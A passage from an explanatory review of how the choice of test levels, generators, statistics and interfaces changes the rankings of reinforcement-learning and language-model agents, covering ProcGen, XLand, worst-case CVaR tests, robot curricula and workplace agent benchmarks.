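Agents need to train on a very large number of levels before they do as well on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, this time drawing a level at random for each attempt. With small sets, the agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. The recommended 500 levels is a compromise that limits the computation needed, and is near the point where agents begin to generalise.

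In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough, even though there was more to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set works as an informal curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others. A small gap between training and test scores is not always a good sign, since in some games it was small only because agents did badly on both. Researchers are still discussing how to interpret the gap, for example in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026).

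### Did methods change places?

Cobbe and colleagues compared four neural networks on the hard setting. Three shared a design but differed in size, and the fourth was a smaller, simpler network that researchers often used for Atari games. Larger networks ranked higher whether agents trained on the full range of levels or on only 500, although size helped more in some games than in others. The small Atari network almost completely failed to learn.

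The comparison between two training methods, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation) and Rainbow, was less uniform. PPO was also used in the later AIQ experiments, and Rainbow combines several improvements to Q-learning. PPO performed more consistently across the 16 games, but Rainbow did significantly better in several of them, so a suite of only those games would have ranked Rainbow first. Rainbow learned nothing useful with its default settings, and the researchers had to change how it trained before it could compete.

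Two variants of the generator suggest how other kinds of agents could change places:

- **Memory.** In the standard levels, agents with and without memory of earlier images score about the same. Several games have versions with larger worlds, in which the agent often sees only a small area around itself. Agents can reliably solve these only by using memory, so a tie on the standard levels should become a clear lead for the agents with memory.
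- **Exploration.** For eight games, Cobbe and colleagues chose a single difficult level on which random actions almost never earn a reward. PPO trained on that level alone for 200 million steps and scored zero in all eight games. A method that explores more could beat PPO here without being better on the full range of levels.

There is less evidence about whether the easy and hard settings rank methods differently. Cobbe and colleagues ran both their comparisons on the hard setting. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) notes that most earlier work had used the easy setting, and that a choice other researchers had made for the hard setting performed poorly on easy levels. A method could therefore rank lower if it isn't retuned for a new setting, as may have happened to MC-AIXI in Vadinský's tests with more symbols.

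The computation required also limits these comparisons. In *Local Feature Swapping*, a method called CLOP beats an older one, mixreg, in 10 of the 16 ProcGen games on the hard setting. CLOP's closest competitor, IDAAC, had no published results on that setting.

### Noise and averaging in published comparisons

Even with the generator fixed, published ProcGen rankings were less certain than they looked. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, re-analysed results for six training methods on the easy setting, using 10 training runs per game for each method. Training involves many random choices, so two runs of the same method can produce agents of quite different strength. Researchers usually did only 3 to 10 runs per game and often reported a single average without a range of uncertainty.

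To calculate that range, Agarwal and colleagues use a *stratified bootstrap*. They draw 10 runs at random from each game's 10, allowing repeats, and calculate the overall score across all the games. They repeat this 50,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the range. Every repetition includes all 16 games, so the range shows how the score might vary if someone retrained the agents and tested them on the same games.

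For the overall score, the paper recommends the *interquartile mean*. With 16 games and 10 runs of each, a method has 160 scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 40 and the highest 40 and averages the remaining 80. A few extreme scores can't dominate it as they can an ordinary mean, and it varies less between sets of runs than the median does. However, if an agent failed completely on 4 of the 16 games, all 40 of those runs could be dropped. For people who care about failures, the paper also suggests reporting the average of the lowest quarter of scores.

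Many papers also divided each method's score on a game by PPO's score before averaging, which gives extra weight to games on which PPO does badly. Suppose PPO scores 0.1 on one game and 0.8 on another, while a new method scores 0.3 and 0.6. Both average 0.45. After dividing by PPO's scores, the new method gets 3 and 0.75, an average of 1.88, and seems 88% better. Agarwal and colleagues found that a small number of games had a large influence on these averages, and recommended averaging scores on the original 0-to-1 scale instead.

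They then estimated how likely each new method was to beat the older ones it was claimed to improve on, meaning the chance that a run of the new method outscores a run of the old one on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC, which alters the images that agents see in training, had only a 40–50% chance of beating Prioritized Level Replay. For several other claimed improvements, the chance was 50–70%.

A figure near 50% can mean that the methods are so similar that chance decides most comparisons, or that each is reliably better on some games. If one method always wins on nine games and always loses on the other seven, the figure is 56%, however many runs the researchers do. More runs would settle the order in the first case, but in the second it depends on which games are in the suite and how much each one counts.

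For these results, Agarwal and colleagues kept the games and level settings the same and changed only how they summarised existing scores and their uncertainty. They found similar effects on Atari, where the ranking of some methods depended on whether they used the median or the interquartile mean. A method called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, because CURL's developers reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues measured both in the same way, DER scored higher.

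They also estimated how scores on 55 Atari games might vary with a different set of games, by resampling the games as well as the runs. This made the intervals much wider. The estimate applies only if the new games resemble the old ones.

### How XLand makes a task

In ProcGen, the rules of each game stay fixed while the levels vary. XLand, which Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, introduced at DeepMind, also varies the goals and the other players. Each task has three parts:

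- **A world.** A program fills a rectangular grid with floor tiles, ramps and platforms, following rules about which pieces can be neighbours. It then places the players and movable objects. For a 9 × 9 grid there are more than 10¹⁶ possible landscapes.
- **A game.** Each player has a goal built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a yellow cube or seeing an opponent. A goal can require several relations at once or offer several options. Hide and seek, for example, takes one relation per player: the seeker has to see the hider, and the hider has to stay out of sight.
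- **Co-players.** One or two other agents pursue goals of their own, which the agent being tested cannot see.

A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal is met.

XLand has far too many possible tasks to test them all. Stooke and colleagues grouped games by how competitive and how balanced they were, then took equal numbers from each group, because a plain random sample could miss important kinds of task. They also added worlds with features that their usual process rarely made, such as central islands and narrow doorways. The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

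### Comparing agents by percentiles

Raw scores in XLand are hard to compare across goals, because one goal may allow 800 points and another only 50. In a plain average, goals with high maximum scores would count most. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's result on each goal by an estimate of the best achievable result, which comes from the best mixture of agents they have trained so far. Each result is an average over worlds against the least favourable mixture of co-players, so it depends on which co-players are included but not on how often each appears.

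The XLand researchers compare agents by percentiles of these normalised scores rather than by a single average. They sort each agent's scores from lowest to highest and record 51 values, from the 0th percentile (the worst score) to the 50th (the median). One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every one of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more. They rejected an average because there was no natural test distribution to average over, and because an average can hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. Scoring agents only on their worst task would reveal such failures, but if even one task is impossible, every agent scores zero.

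This rule is designed to penalize specialists. Suppose that agent A from the earlier example scores 90% on every easy task and 20% on every hard one, while agent B scores 70% and 40%. If 70% of the tasks are easy, A has the higher average, but neither agent is better under the percentile rule, because B leads at the lowest percentiles and A leads at the median. If 60% of the tasks are hard, every percentile up to the median falls among the hard tasks, so B is better.

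The ranking therefore still depends on the generator. Percentiles also don't show which tasks an agent fails. Suppose one agent scores 90% on one kind of task and 30% on another, while a second agent scores 20% and 80%. If the two kinds are equally common, the first agent is ahead at every percentile, even though it scores 50 points lower on half of the tasks. The earlier condition for a lead to hold under every generator compares the agents task by task, so the first agent's lead doesn't meet it.

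The validation metric also changed during training. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. They chose which agents to keep using a separate validation set, whose only co-players at first were one that never moved and one that acted at random. After each generation, they added the best new agent to the co-players and to the calculation of the best achievable result. A validation score of 80% in the third generation is therefore not comparable to 80% in the fifth. The published comparisons between generations avoid this problem because they use the test set, which has the same seven co-players throughout.

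### Results on held-out and hand-made tasks

On the held-out test set, the agents improved across the range.

| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the estimate of the best achievable result came from earlier agents. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the final agent never scored and concluded that all were impossible. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent earned some reward on every task that a human could solve, although one point out of 900 was enough to count.

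The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including some that their generator would make very rarely or never. The final agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65% of the best possible result. In one task the agent had to reach an object on a platform with no ramp, which never happened in training. After throwing objects around for a few seconds, it used one of them as a ramp. On several other hand-made tasks it never scored at all:

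- In worlds with a chasm, it fell in and couldn't get out. The training worlds contained no inescapable areas.
- It failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors.
- It failed to lead a co-player to a particular floor, even though this co-player was programmed to follow it.

So an agent that earned reward on every solvable task from one source scored zero on some tasks from another. In the last case, the agent succeeded consistently after about 30 minutes of extra training on a similar task.

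There is also a little evidence that agents keep their ranking when the source of the tasks changes. The fifth-generation agent did better than the fourth on the generated test tasks and on most of the hand-made tasks for which Stooke and colleagues describe both, including capture the flag and hide and seek. But these were two versions of one system, and the newer had learned from the older, so they were less likely to have opposite strengths than two unrelated agents.

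### AdA and the 1,000-task test

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, had to learn new rules during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. The agent often couldn't see the rules and had to discover them by experiment. It got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. Its score was the reward from the last attempt.

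The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, with any games that appeared in training removed. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. To make scores comparable between tasks, Bauer and colleagues divided each one by the score of a version of AdA that had extra training on the test tasks. They usually summarised the results by the median or the 20th percentile. Larger networks scored higher on both, but size made more difference at the 20th percentile, so the choice of percentile affects how much better a large network looks. Most of these comparisons used a single training run for each version, on the grounds that runs varied little.

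A second test compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls. Both AdA and the people improved with more attempts, AdA at least as quickly. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people failed, probably because these needed very precise control. Which of them looks more capable therefore depends on how much of the test requires tool use and how much requires precise control.

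Bauer and colleagues never trained AdA on the 30 hand-made tasks, but they used its results on them to choose the training settings for their best agent. This probably raised that agent's scores on those tasks somewhat, much as the choice among 400 settings helped the Q-learning program in the Valencia experiment. The 1,000 generated tasks don't have this problem, but they come from the same distribution as AdA's training tasks.

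### When developers make both the training and the test tasks

ProcGen and XLand each generate their own training and test environments, which gives researchers unusual control over what is held out. For XLand, Stooke and colleagues could measure how similar two worlds or two games were, and they kept anything too close to a test task out of the validation set. Testers who rely on tasks from the internet can rarely be so sure that an agent hasn't seen something similar.

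The disadvantage of using the same generator for training and test tasks is that both leave out the same situations. XLand's generator made no inescapable chasms for training, so agents had no reason to avoid them, and a test set built by the same rules wouldn't reveal the problem, however large it was. The 42 hand-made tasks exposed this failure because the researchers who designed them deliberately didn't follow the generator's rules. But those researchers were on the same team that built the generator, and may have overlooked other situations.

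A ranking of agents can be fair if they all trained on the same generator, because they then have the same advantage on its test tasks. Most comparisons in the XLand papers meet this condition, since they are between different versions of the developers' own agents. An agent that had not trained on the generator could rank low simply because the goals and objects were unfamiliar.

A test generator built by a second team would be a stronger check, especially if that team didn't know the details of the training generator. Other researchers have taken a different approach and searched for the levels on which an agent does worst.

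### How researchers have used the suites since

Researchers still use ProcGen, but not always in its original form. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard easy protocol, with 200 training levels and separate levels for testing. *Impoola* (2025) describes the hard setting as 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, twice the levels and half the steps that Cobbe and colleagues recommended. Results on "hard ProcGen" may therefore come from agents trained on quite different numbers of levels and steps.

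Many researchers also use only some of the games. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports results on four and *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) on six, and the only game they share is a space shooter called StarPilot. Their averages therefore cover mostly different games. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) chose its games partly because earlier methods had done badly on them. That is a reasonable way to look for progress on hard problems, but a new method's lead on such games may be larger than its lead on all 16. *Building2Building* (2026) raises the wider concern that researchers who keep testing on the same suites may fit their methods to them, and proposes a benchmark based on real-world applications.

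XLand's main influence has been through a simpler, open version. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, moved its system of rules and goals into a two-dimensional grid world that runs at millions of steps per second. They also published ready-made sets of millions of tasks, so different groups can test agents on the same ones. *XLand-100B* (2024) builds on this with a large dataset for training agents that, like AdA, learn within a task. It notes that much of the earlier work in this area used either very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones, because training on many different tasks took so much computation.

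## Random, hand-made and worst-case levels compared

In *unsupervised environment design* (UED), an algorithm chooses the levels on which an agent trains, for example by looking for ones the agent can't yet handle. UED researchers have scored the same trained agents on random levels, on levels designed by hand, and on the levels where each agent does worst. The agents don't change between tests, so any change in their ranking comes from either the choice of levels or noise.

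### How an algorithm chooses training levels

The simplest approach is *domain randomisation*, which draws training levels at random. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes the more selective methods as a game between an agent and an adversary that picks its levels. An adversary that tries to minimise the agent's score often picks impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. Most recent methods instead select levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score on that level. An impossible level has zero regret, because no agent could do better.

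The best achievable score is rarely known, so these methods estimate regret. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), one of the methods in the ProcGen comparisons, draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels. Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual estimates correlate more with the agent's success rate than with its regret. Averaged over training, agents already succeeded 84–97% of the time on the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored.

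The paper's own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), picks the levels with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This product is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds.

### The objection to hand-made test levels

UED researchers usually test their agents on a small set of hand-made levels. In *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) added a preference for unfamiliar situations to both ACCEL and PLR, and tested the agents on eight human-designed mazes. The new version of ACCEL beat the original in all eight, but the two did about equally well in much larger mazes of 51 × 51 squares. In those large mazes, the addition raised PLR's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%.

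Rutherford and colleagues accept that hand-made levels show how agents perform on tasks relevant to people, but they have two objections. The choice of levels is arbitrary, so the scores don't represent general performance. Hand-made levels also don't test a central claim of UED, that it produces agents that cope with the worst levels that are still solvable. They propose this test instead:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels, keeping only those in which the agent can reach the goal.
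2. Run the agent ten times on each level.
3. Find the few per cent of levels on which it did worst.
4. Run it again on those levels and report its average success rate in the new runs.

The check for solvability matters because every agent fails on impossible levels, which could otherwise fill up the worst few per cent.

### Conditional value at risk

This procedure estimates *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), an agent's average score on its own worst few per cent of levels. Suppose a test has ten equally likely levels.

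| Agent | Levels 1–6 | Levels 7–8 | Levels 9–10 | Average | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 90% | 20% | 82% | 20% |
| Y | 80% | 40% | 90% | 74% | 40% |

CVaR at 20% is the average over the worst two levels out of ten. X has the higher average and Y the higher CVaR. (CVaR at 100% is just the ordinary average.)

X's worst levels are 9 and 10, while Y's are 7 and 8, so their CVaR scores come from different levels. Y's higher CVaR means its worst failures are less severe than X's, not that it does better on any particular set of hard levels. On levels 7 and 8, Y trails X by 50 points.

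CVaR also limits how far a change of distribution can lower a score. An agent's CVaR at 20% is the lowest average it could get from any generator that makes no level more than five times as common as in the original test. Y would therefore average at least 40% under any such generator, and X at least 20%. But different generators produce these two minimums, so the minimums don't show which agent would score higher under a given generator. The limit doesn't cover levels that the original generator never makes.

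### Why the worst levels need fresh runs

An agent may fail a level because the level is hard for it or because the agent was unlucky. If testers pick the levels with the most failures and score the agent on those same runs, the agent's bad luck lowers its score.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated an extreme case in which an agent makes four attempts at each of 2,000 levels and has a 50% chance of success every time. No level is harder than any other, so the agent's true CVaR at 25% (its average success rate on the worst quarter of levels) is 0.5. When the researchers used the same attempts both to choose the worst levels and to score the agent on them, they got 0.19.

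A short calculation gives the same figure. By chance, the agent fails all four attempts on about 125 levels and succeeds once on about 500. The worst 500 levels are therefore the 125 with no successes and 375 with one. Their average success rate is 375 × 0.25 / 500, or 0.19. When the researchers chose the levels using one set of attempts and scored them on another, the average was 0.49.

This bias can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent that always fails on 15% of levels and always succeeds on the rest has a true CVaR at 25% of 0.40. Scoring it on the same attempts gives the correct figure because its result on each level never varies. It would appear to beat the agent in the simulation by 0.40 to 0.19, although that agent's true CVaR is higher, at 0.50.

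Scores from fresh runs tend to be slightly too high, because some of the chosen levels are not really among the agent's worst. This error is smaller than the one fresh runs correct, which makes scores too low. More attempts per level reduce both errors.

### Where worst-case tests separated the methods

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomisation and several versions of PLR and ACCEL. In their main tests, SFL usually performed best regardless of which levels they tested on, but its lead varied.

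One set of tests used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. The methods had about the same average score across all random levels because they all solved the vast majority. SFL was clearly ahead on the worst levels, and no other practical method matched it on both these and a difficult hand-made set.

In Minigrid, a maze game where the agent sees only a small area in front of it, most methods did about equally well on the hand-made levels, but SFL led by a significant margin on the worst random ones. In XLand-MiniGrid, the open version of XLand, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation on both the standard evaluation tasks and the worst ones.

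The researchers then made the random levels easier. When they cut the number of walls in the Minigrid mazes from 60 to at most 30, the methods scored almost the same even on their worst levels, and variants of PLR and ACCEL that train only on selected levels did slightly better than the rest. In JaxNav, SFL kept a significant lead after they halved the maximum density of obstacles, because steering is difficult there even with few obstacles. So the result of a worst-case test also depends on how the testers set up the generator, and choosing 60 walls or 30 is a design decision much like drawing a maze by hand.

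In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) applied the same CVaR procedure to a new method, NCC, which gives each stored level a probability and gradually shifts probability towards levels with high regret or high learnability. On Minigrid, where the researchers could calculate regret exactly, NCC improved on earlier methods on the usual test mazes, and the regret-based version had a much larger lead on the worst levels.

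In XLand-MiniGrid and Craftax, a more complex game, the CVaR results roughly matched the ordinary test results. NCC performed best in XLand-MiniGrid, but only when it used learnability. In Craftax, it performed about as well as a generalised version of SFL. The levels in the ordinary Craftax test come from the same distribution as random training levels, which may help explain why the two kinds of test gave similar results.

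### Comparing two methods level by level

An average or a CVaR score doesn't show whether one method is better on nearly every level or each is better on different ones. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also plot every random level on a grid, with one method's success rate on each axis. In the earlier example, X would be ahead on eight levels and Y on two.

Chance produces some differences on individual levels. For each level, Gilewicz and colleagues calculate how far apart two identical agents would typically score with the same number of attempts. They combine 40 attempts per level for each method, from five separately trained agents. If both methods have a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates will differ by about 9 points on average. Two methods are indistinguishable level by level if their typical difference is no larger than chance would produce, even if each seems to win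 on hundreds of levels.

### Curricula and easy starts on four-legged robots

Gilewicz and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in October 2026. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula (methods for choosing training levels) and ran each combination five times, for 350 training runs. A level is a patch of ground described by eight numbers, such as the steepness of its slope and the height of its stairs. The robot succeeds if it travels a set distance without falling.

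The controls included a version of domain randomisation that shrinks every feature of a random level to a tenth of its full size, with no further selection. This was meant to test how much of a curriculum's benefit comes simply from starting on easy levels.

The main random test shrinks the features to a quarter of full size, because most of the robots rarely succeed on full-size terrain. The *held-out* test uses seven kinds of terrain that the researchers designed separately, including regular stairs, trenches and waves, each at four strengths. The table gives average success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour.

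| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full-size terrain | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Domain randomisation, easy terrain | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL with learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
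| SFL | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |

The terrain curriculum, a common method in robotics, makes the ground harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it makes little progress. "Learning progress" means that ACCEL favours levels on which the agent has recently improved. The version of SFL here is adapted to use PLR's store of levels.

On the random levels, easy domain randomisation did about as well as the terrain curriculum on both robots, so an easy start accounts for most of the curriculum's benefit there. But on held-out terrain it trailed the curriculum by 7 points on Go1 and 14.5 on Barkour, so the answer to the question in the study's title depends on which terrain is used for testing.

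Domain randomisation on full-size terrain did poorly even when tested on the same kind of terrain. On Go1, it succeeded on 3.9% of full-size levels, compared with 13.2% for the easy version and 19.1% for the terrain curriculum. Training on the test distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank, possibly because the robot learns little from levels where it almost always falls.

Two of the methods also reversed order depending on the test levels. On Barkour, easy domain randomisation beat SFL by 28 points on random levels but lost to it by 17 on held-out terrain. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 2.6 points for either method on either test, so noise can't explain the reversal.

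The changes at the very top are less certain. The leading method differed between the two tests on three of the five robots:

- **Go1:** ACCEL with learning progress led on random levels, and the terrain curriculum on held-out terrain.
- **Go2:** the terrain curriculum led on random levels, and ACCEL on held-out terrain.
- **Barkour:** the terrain curriculum led on random levels, and SFL on held-out terrain.

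For three of the five robots, Go1, Go2 and Barkour, different methods led on random levels and on held-out terrain. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only on held-out terrain for Go1 and Go2, and only on random levels for Barkour. For the other two robots, W01-TEK and Spot, the same method led on both tests.

### Harder levels or different levels

The robot study also reports CVaR on the worst quarter of the same random levels, so we can compare the effect of focusing on an agent's failures with that of changing the kind of terrain. The table gives Kendall's tau between rankings of all 14 methods, calculated from the published averages.

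| Robot | Random levels and their worst quarter | Random levels and held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Go1 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Go2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Barkour | 0.97 | 0.41 |

On Barkour, ranking the methods on the worst quarter of levels instead of all levels reversed the order of one pair out of 91, while ranking them on held-out terrain reversed 27. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on all four robots, changing the terrain reordered the methods more than using the worst quarter did. The worst-quarter (CVaR) ranking stayed close to the ordinary one partly because both use the same levels. On W01-TEK, it added almost no information because the levels with the most failures in one set of attempts were no harder than average in the next. Domain randomisation scored 84.5% on all levels and 84.6% on the worst quarter.

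Spot was the exception because the method with the highest average on its random levels was not among the best on its worst quarter, though the 14 averages differed by at most 3.8 points.

Changing the robot can also affect how methods rank. On random levels, the rankings for four of the five robots agreed fairly well with one another (Spearman's rho between 0.53 and 0.86), but the ranking for the fifth, Spot, correlated negatively with each of them (rho between −0.61 and −0.28). Gilewicz and colleagues compare methods separately for each robot because the same levels are not equally hard for all of them. They recommend that developers of new curricula report results on both random and held-out terrain.

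## Experiments that change the generator for language-model agents

A language model can attempt a new kind of task from written instructions, without training on it first, so researchers can keep the model fixed and change only where its tasks come from. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this or come close, by changing a generator's difficulty setting, the files an agent can see, the interface it works through or the tools it can use. In all of them, the model runs inside a *harness*, the software that passes it observations and carries out the actions it chooses.

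### Four difficulty settings in one generator

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) compared language models with trained game-playing agents on 37 small grid-world tasks, such as finding keys to open doors, pushing boxes onto targets and guiding sheep into a pen. A program generates the layouts at four difficulty settings, from easy to expert, with larger grids, more objects and more constraints at higher settings. Every agent played the same 25 layouts of each task at each setting, or 925 layouts per setting.

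GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-4B are language models with no training on these tasks. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-4B trained on 250,000 examples of good moves from hand-written programs that solve the tasks. The PPO agent, trained with the same method as in the ProcGen and AIQ experiments, learned from scratch by trial and error, using images of the grid. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
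|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| PPO | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

The fine-tuned model came first at every setting and the untrained Qwen came last. PPO beat GPT-5 mini by 11.2 points on easy levels but trailed it by 5.5 to 8.5 points at the other three settings. If those three settings split the rest of the test equally, PPO has the higher average when easy levels make up more than about 38% of the test.

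These figures have no published margins of error, but if the attempts are independent, the standard error of the gap between PPO and GPT-5 mini is roughly 2 to 2.5 points at each setting. All four gaps are more than twice that, so a new set of layouts for the same 37 tasks would probably give the same reversal, but a new set of tasks might not. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the hand-written solver, PPO's overall score has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.37, and GPT-5 mini's score of 0.309 is well inside it.

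However, Berseth trained 148 separate PPO networks, one for each task at each setting, so the network that plays easy mazes never plays medium ones. The reversal therefore shows that a training method, rather than a single agent, can beat a language model at one setting and lose to it at another. The other three agents are the same at every setting, and their order never changes.

PPO's lead on easy levels also depends on how long it trained. In checks during training, its success rate on easy levels rose from 44% after 500,000 steps to 68% after 2 million, so with a quarter of the training it might not have beaten GPT-5 mini at any setting. PPO also saw the last four images, while GPT-5 mini saw only the current map and had no record of its earlier moves. The fine-tuned model, like the XLand agents, trained on tasks from the generator used for the test, which may account for part of its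 lead.

Changing the mix of task types could change the agents' ranking more than changing the difficulty would. On the scale from random play to the hand-written solver, the fine-tuned model led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini led on tasks that require adapting to new or shifting rules (0.437 to the fine-tuned model's 0.350), and PPO led on tasks with several characters (0.432 to 0.348). GPT-5 mini would overtake the fine-tuned model overall only if adaptation tasks made up more than about two thirds of the test. The test has only three adaptation tasks, so GPT-5 mini's lead on them could depend on the particular tasks chosen.

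### A whole company or a few selected files

In many workplace tests, experts prepare a small set of files for each task. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how this preparation affects the results. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records that a real one donated, including job roles that determine which files each employee can open. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also selected the files they thought an agent would need for each task.

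The agents then did the same tasks with either all the files the employee could see or only the files one expert had selected. Some employees could see 775 files, while the experts selected a median of nine. Each agent did each task eight times, four times with all the files and twice with each expert's selection. The researchers scored the resulting 192 runs against 72 criteria.

| Agent | All the employee's files | Files selected by an expert |
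|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| All three | 68.0% | 76.7% |

The overall difference of 8.7 points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, which is wide because there were only eight tasks. The difference came from searching for evidence. With all the files available, agents read the evidence they needed for 72.8% of the criteria, compared with 90.4% when an expert had done part of the job by selecting the files. Once they had found the evidence, they passed about equally often (84.2% and 82.7%).

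In one task, agents had to defend how the company had validated a process. Their pass rate was 13 points lower with the selected files, although they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that help make sense of that evidence.

The three agents kept the same overall order, but Grok gained about twice as much as the other two, so its gap to Claude shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Claude's advantage comes from finding evidence. That is plausible, but each score rests on 288 checks. If the checks were independent, the 6.5-point change in the gap would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be noise. The best agent also differed between conditions in three of the eight tasks, but those comparisons use only 20 to 56 checks per agent in each condition.

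Hua and Lian also report that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. Much of this may be noise too. In three tasks the experts had picked the same files, so the agents faced identical environments. In one of these, an assessment of a product's shelf life, the published figures imply pass rates of about 67% with one expert's files and 80% with the other's. This 13.3-point difference was the largest in any task, and the experts' choice of files can't have caused it.

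These averages would be above zero even if the experts' choices made no difference, because they ignore which expert's files did better. If every check had an independent 77% chance of passing, two identical environments would differ by roughly 6.5 points in a typical task. The real noise could be lower, since agents pass some checks every time, or higher, since the checks within one run are related. Researchers would need more runs per selection, or more experts who choose different files, to separate the expert's effect from chance.

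### The same tasks through a different interface

In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed how agents carry them out. Their test, ERP-Bench, has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. In a typical task, the agent must fill customers' orders on time at the lowest cost, using warehouse stock, suppliers or the company's own factory.

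The tasks come from 29 patterns that the researchers developed with experienced users of such software. Each pattern is a mathematical optimisation problem. A program varies the quantities, prices and deadlines, and a solver finds the best possible result. The instructions, starting records and automatic checker all come from the same specification, so they are less likely to contradict each other than if people wrote them separately.

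Agents worked through one of three interfaces. In the coding version, they wrote scripts that communicated directly with Odoo. In the browser version, they operated its web pages using a text description of their contents. In the computer-use version, they saw screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Coding | Browser | Computer use |
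|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.3% | 12.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 44.3% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.3% | 7.3% | 0% (stopped early) |

GPT-5.5 led Claude by 12.3 points in coding but trailed it by more than 20 in both of the other versions. With 300 tasks, the standard error of these gaps is about 4 points or less, so sampling noise is a very unlikely explanation. Technical failures don't explain the reversal either. More of GPT-5.5's browser attempts ended without a usable result and were counted as failures (154 of 1,500, compared with 65 for Claude). But excluding these attempts raises GPT-5.5's success rate per attempt only from 9.7% to about 10.8%, while Claude's is about 30%.

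This is the clearest reversal between fixed models in these studies, although the versions use the same generator of business problems and differ instead in what an agent sees and can do. Rana and Ivanov point out that the versions also provide different tools, so the results compare complete systems and don't isolate the effect of the interface. Even so, a company that used the coding results to choose a model for work in its web browser would have chosen the wrong one.

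The harness can also determine whether one model looks better than another. In Berseth's grid worlds, Qwen3.5-4B and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.023 and 0.020 when they had to choose a move immediately. When the prompt told them to reason briefly first, they scored 0.228 and 0.094. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 0.45 with either harness, so the effect of a prompt also depends on the agent's training.

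### Environments meant to be harder

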